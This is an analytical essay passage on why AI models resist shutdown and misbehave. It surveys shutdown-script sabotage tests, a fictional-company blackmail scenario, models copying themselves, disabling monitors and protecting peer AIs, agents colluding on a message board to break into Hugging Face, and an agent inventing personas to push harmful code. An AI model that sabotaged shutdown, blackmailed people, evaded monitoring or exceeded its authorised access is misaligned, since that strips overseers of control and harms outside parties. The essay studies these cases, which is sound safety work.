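- Disregard for limits: it does whatever completes the task, even if that breaks rules, and whether or not anyone threatens to switch it off.
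- Misread instructions: it thinks it is doing what people asked.

A system with a drive to survive should resist shutdown even when it has no task left, whereas one that resists only to finish a task should let people switch it off once the task is done. If a system resists because it has misread its instructions, clearer instructions should be enough to end the resistance.

### Palisade's maths test

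Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. It gave a model a series of maths problems and had it run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. The model could make the request and accept the shutdown, or disable the script and carry on.

In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions said to allow it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of the evidence by the engineer Cheng Siong Chin (2026), reports these figures.

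Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% when it also said that the instruction took priority over any other.

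Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different result from Thorstad's for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. Both may be right, because Palisade put the shutdown instruction sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Palisade found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt. Thorstad's figures are for the user's message, so the 97% probably comes from the system prompt. It would be odd if a strong drive to survive depended so much on where an instruction appeared.

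One of Palisade's results does suggest such a drive. Chin reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. He doesn't think this shows that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He points out that the maths test was a single task in which nothing harmful happened, and he attributes most of the problem to one model out of 13. That attribution is fair for the runs in which the user told the models to comply. But without that instruction, three leading models resisted, and people who set an agent to work may not think to include it.

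### Did the models misread their instructions?

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might not know which instruction had priority, since they had been told to solve the problems but also given a notice that would stop them from doing so. Their 2025 paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it accepted shutdown at once |
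|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying had priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after they wiped it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. They scored a model that tried to save its answers first the same as one that disabled the script. With the clearer instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

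The last two versions are the most informative about motive. A strong drive to survive should have appeared when the researchers threatened to wipe the model, and again when it had finished its work and had no other reason to stay on. The researchers say a mild preference for survival is still possible, but that this test can't detect it because small changes in wording have large effects.

Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. In a third of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. After an advance warning, Gemini failed to comply less often, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89% of those failures.

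In the discussion under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reader objected that the earlier instructions hadn't been very ambiguous, since someone taking a maths quiz who had been told to let people take their pen wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a closer comparison. A player who heard that taking the key would end the game might well assume that the real puzzle was to get the key without ending it. The reader seems right about the version with a warning, where a person would have understood what to do. But the model had reason to suspect a trick, because the problems were trivially easy and the notice was dramatic.

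Palisade's researchers agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour, and say they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. They dispute that clear instructions solve the problem, because some models still resisted shutdown under their strictest wording. The Google DeepMind team also found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. Someone who tries enough wordings can probably find one that removes or produces almost any bad behaviour, so it matters how hard the researchers had to search. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt.

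People disagree more sharply over whether it is reassuring if a model seeks survival only as a means to an end. One of the Google DeepMind researchers distinguishes a model that keeps itself running to finish its current task from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. He finds the first kind much less worrying because people can restrain it by telling it that obeying them has priority. A critic answers that seeking survival to finish a task is exactly how instrumental convergence works. An AI could work out afresh in each conversation that staying on would help, without any lasting wish to survive. On this view, clear instructions worked only because today's models give them more weight than this reasoning. The maths test can't settle whether agents trained on longer and harder tasks will do the same.

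### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes tests that gave 16 models from several developers a chance to avoid shutdown through blackmail. Each model played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's emails and can send its own without anyone's approval. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will replace Alex with another AI system that afternoon. In the main version, the researchers also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, and its replacement would have the opposite goal.

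Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The researchers had deliberately removed the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical means when they were available. The rates therefore measure how often a model chooses blackmail over failure, a choice few real office assistants will face.

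The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In some versions, the emails made clear that the model would not be replaced, but the company was moving away from the model's assigned goal. In others, the model faced replacement but had no assigned goal, and the new system had the same priorities. Some models misbehaved under each condition, but none did when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict.

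When a model misbehaves without being threatened, a drive to survive can't be the cause. Blackmail is harder to explain as a way of finishing a task when there is no conflict of goals, because the replacement would have carried on the same work. In a passage that a reader quotes under the Google DeepMind post, Anthropic says that most models still blackmailed Kyle in that version. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, or that the new system might not have the same priorities. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

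Misread instructions don't explain this behavior well, because the models often did it even when directly ordered not to. Such orders made the behavior less common but did not eliminate it.

Imitation is a more plausible explanation. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a villainous executive and an imminent deadline, and a model that has read thousands of thrillers might continue the plot without caring what happened to itself. But when Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed Kyle in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. If the model had only been acting out a story, it might have blackmailed him more often when it recognised the story as fiction. The difference isn't decisive, because training may have taught the model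 to behave well whenever it suspects a test.

### Later tests

OpenAI's o1 had already shown some of this behaviour in tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024. Apollo gave it a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that a new model would replace it. Chin recounts that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and, in a related test, tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1% of runs. Apollo said the tests measured what o1 could do, not what it was inclined to do.

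More recently, a Google DeepMind team also found that self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). The team added that companies almost never use prompts that stress a goal's importance in practice.

Chin's review reports no new experiments but covers several later ones. In December 2025, Palisade moved its shutdown test from a simulated computer to a robot. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot's resistance but didn't eliminate it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had lowered the blackmail rate in one of its tests from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test, though some of the improvement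 could come from the models recognising the test, which has been famous since 2025.

The effect of the stories is modest evidence for imitation. If training on stories about well-behaved machines makes a model less likely to blackmail people, training on stories about murderous ones may have made it more likely to. But the training also included explicit principles, and it could have reduced blackmail even if imitation wasn't the cause.

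Chin expects the motive behind blackmail to reappear in other forms, and points out that Anthropic found four other kinds of bad behaviour in its newer tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Helping with fraud doesn't obviously protect the AI or its goals, so these findings show that safety training was incomplete, but not that a single motive explains all these behaviours.

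In 2026, researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether a model would protect another AI that it had worked well with. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, although the prompts didn't stress any goal. Self-preservation doesn't easily explain this, and neither does an unfinished task of the model's own. The model may have been imitating people in books and films, who often rescue their friends, but this is only a reasonable guess.

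### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks (30–40%, the test's creators estimate) were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw the agent was supposed to use didn't give it a way in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so they discovered one another and set up a message board.

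Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into its servers and gained access to private records. About 95% of the agents were copies of an experimental OpenAI model that the company didn't plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

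The agents could already produce the answers they needed, but they held back because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in those answers. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the supposed scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, 66 in gaining shared equipment or passwords, and 21 in helping their peers.

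These counts are less reliable than they look. The investigators had so much material that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to label it, and they didn't check the labels carefully. They say they can't rule out that the model sometimes misled them.

Agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them, so misread instructions don't explain the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it regarded that as manipulating a person. In almost 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did.

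A drive to survive doesn't explain the attack any better. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own run or ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. The agents called one such outcome "permadeath". One volunteer wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, but it decided that the information was worth more to the others. Many volunteers also believed they had already lost their chance to pass, and another agent dropped an experiment that might have spoiled its own score. Their reasoning suggests that they were mostly weighing the chance of a passing score, for themselves or for the group.

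It is less clear why the agents gave any weight to the group's interests. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. That training might explain the behavior, but the investigation did not examine whether it does.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations on the internet.

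Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone questioned it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look innocent. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

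According to AISI, the agents behaved this way because they were trying to complete the task. The researchers had given them internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters and not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agents understood that the people were real.

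The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The genie in a folk tale grants a wish by means the wisher would never have approved, as also happened to King Midas.

Newer models still behave this way. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this type more often than the company's earlier models, this time entirely in simulation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many runs went well.

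### Which explanations the evidence can separate

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to survive | More resistance when models would never run again; blackmail with no conflict of goals | Full compliance once the task was done; agents that ended their own runs to help others |
| Survival as a means | Resistance in the middle of a task and none afterwards | Blackmail when the replacement would do the same work |
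| Imitation | Less blackmail after training that included stories about good AI; protection of other systems | Less blackmail when the model thought the situation was fictional |
| Disregard for limits | Attacks on outsiders when nobody had threatened the agents | Occasional refusals on ethical grounds |
| Misread instructions | Much less resistance after clearer instructions | Blackmail despite direct orders; agents that wrote that they were breaking the rules |

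A test helps to choose between two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose someone considers a drive to survive and disregard for limits equally likely explanations of a model's behavior. Both would lead a model to disable a shutdown script in the middle of a task, so seeing that happen should hardly change their mind. Full compliance with shutdown after the task would be stronger evidence. If a model that disregards limits would comply with probability 0.9 and a model with a drive to survive with probability 0.1, seeing it comply makes disregard for limits nine times as likely as the drive.

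The evidence therefore counts fairly strongly against a powerful, general drive to survive in the models tested this way. It is much less useful for telling whether a model resists shutdown because it must survive to finish its task or because it disregards limits, since a shutdown is also an obstacle to the task. A cleaner test would promise the model that another system would finish its work. Anthropic came close by telling models that a like-minded system would replace them, but some models didn't believe it.

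Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because human writing contains examples of almost every motive. A model that had learned to copy a frightened character might behave exactly like one that had learned to value its own survival. A model's written reasoning does not reliably show which explanation is right, because it may leave out what caused the behaviour.

These cases may have different explanations. Gemini seems mostly to have been confused about its instructions, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly weren't. Palisade has suggested that a disregard for limits might come from training on maths and coding problems, where developers reward correct final answers and may also end up rewarding models for getting around obstacles. Heylighen's defence of AI relied on training that rewards pleasing users, but an agent that learns from whether its code passes a test has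 a different incentive.

### Why none of this was a conquest

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved more like students who break into an examiner's office to find out how the exam is marked than like Cortés. They were trying to get a passing score in a test that would soon be over. Nothing in METR's report suggests that they aimed to rule anyone or had plans for Hugging Face after the test. The shutdown and blackmail tests had no real victims, and the agent that tried to deceive a maintainer in AISI's tests did so to solve a puzzle.

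The agents also couldn't keep what they took. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of those wrote that it would wait, and another posted on the message board that a password no longer worked. OpenAI says that agents broke into more of its own systems over the following week, but METR did not investigate those break-ins.

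Some of the agents nevertheless fit the definition of hostile AI, at least for a few days. They deliberately acted against people's interests because people's rules and passwords kept them from reaching a goal. They did not get this motive from an evolutionary struggle, and nobody at OpenAI meant to give it to them. But their goals were not large or lasting enough to make ruling people worthwhile.

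One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. The strongest support for that view may be how the agents worked together. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were sharing discoveries on the board. Later, a few coordinators gave out assignments, other agents recruited volunteers, and hundreds switched to the attack on Hugging Face within a morning. They also duplicated work, quarrelled and believed false theories about how their own systems worked. But they organised without being told to, and much faster than Cortés, who needed months to assemble his coalition.
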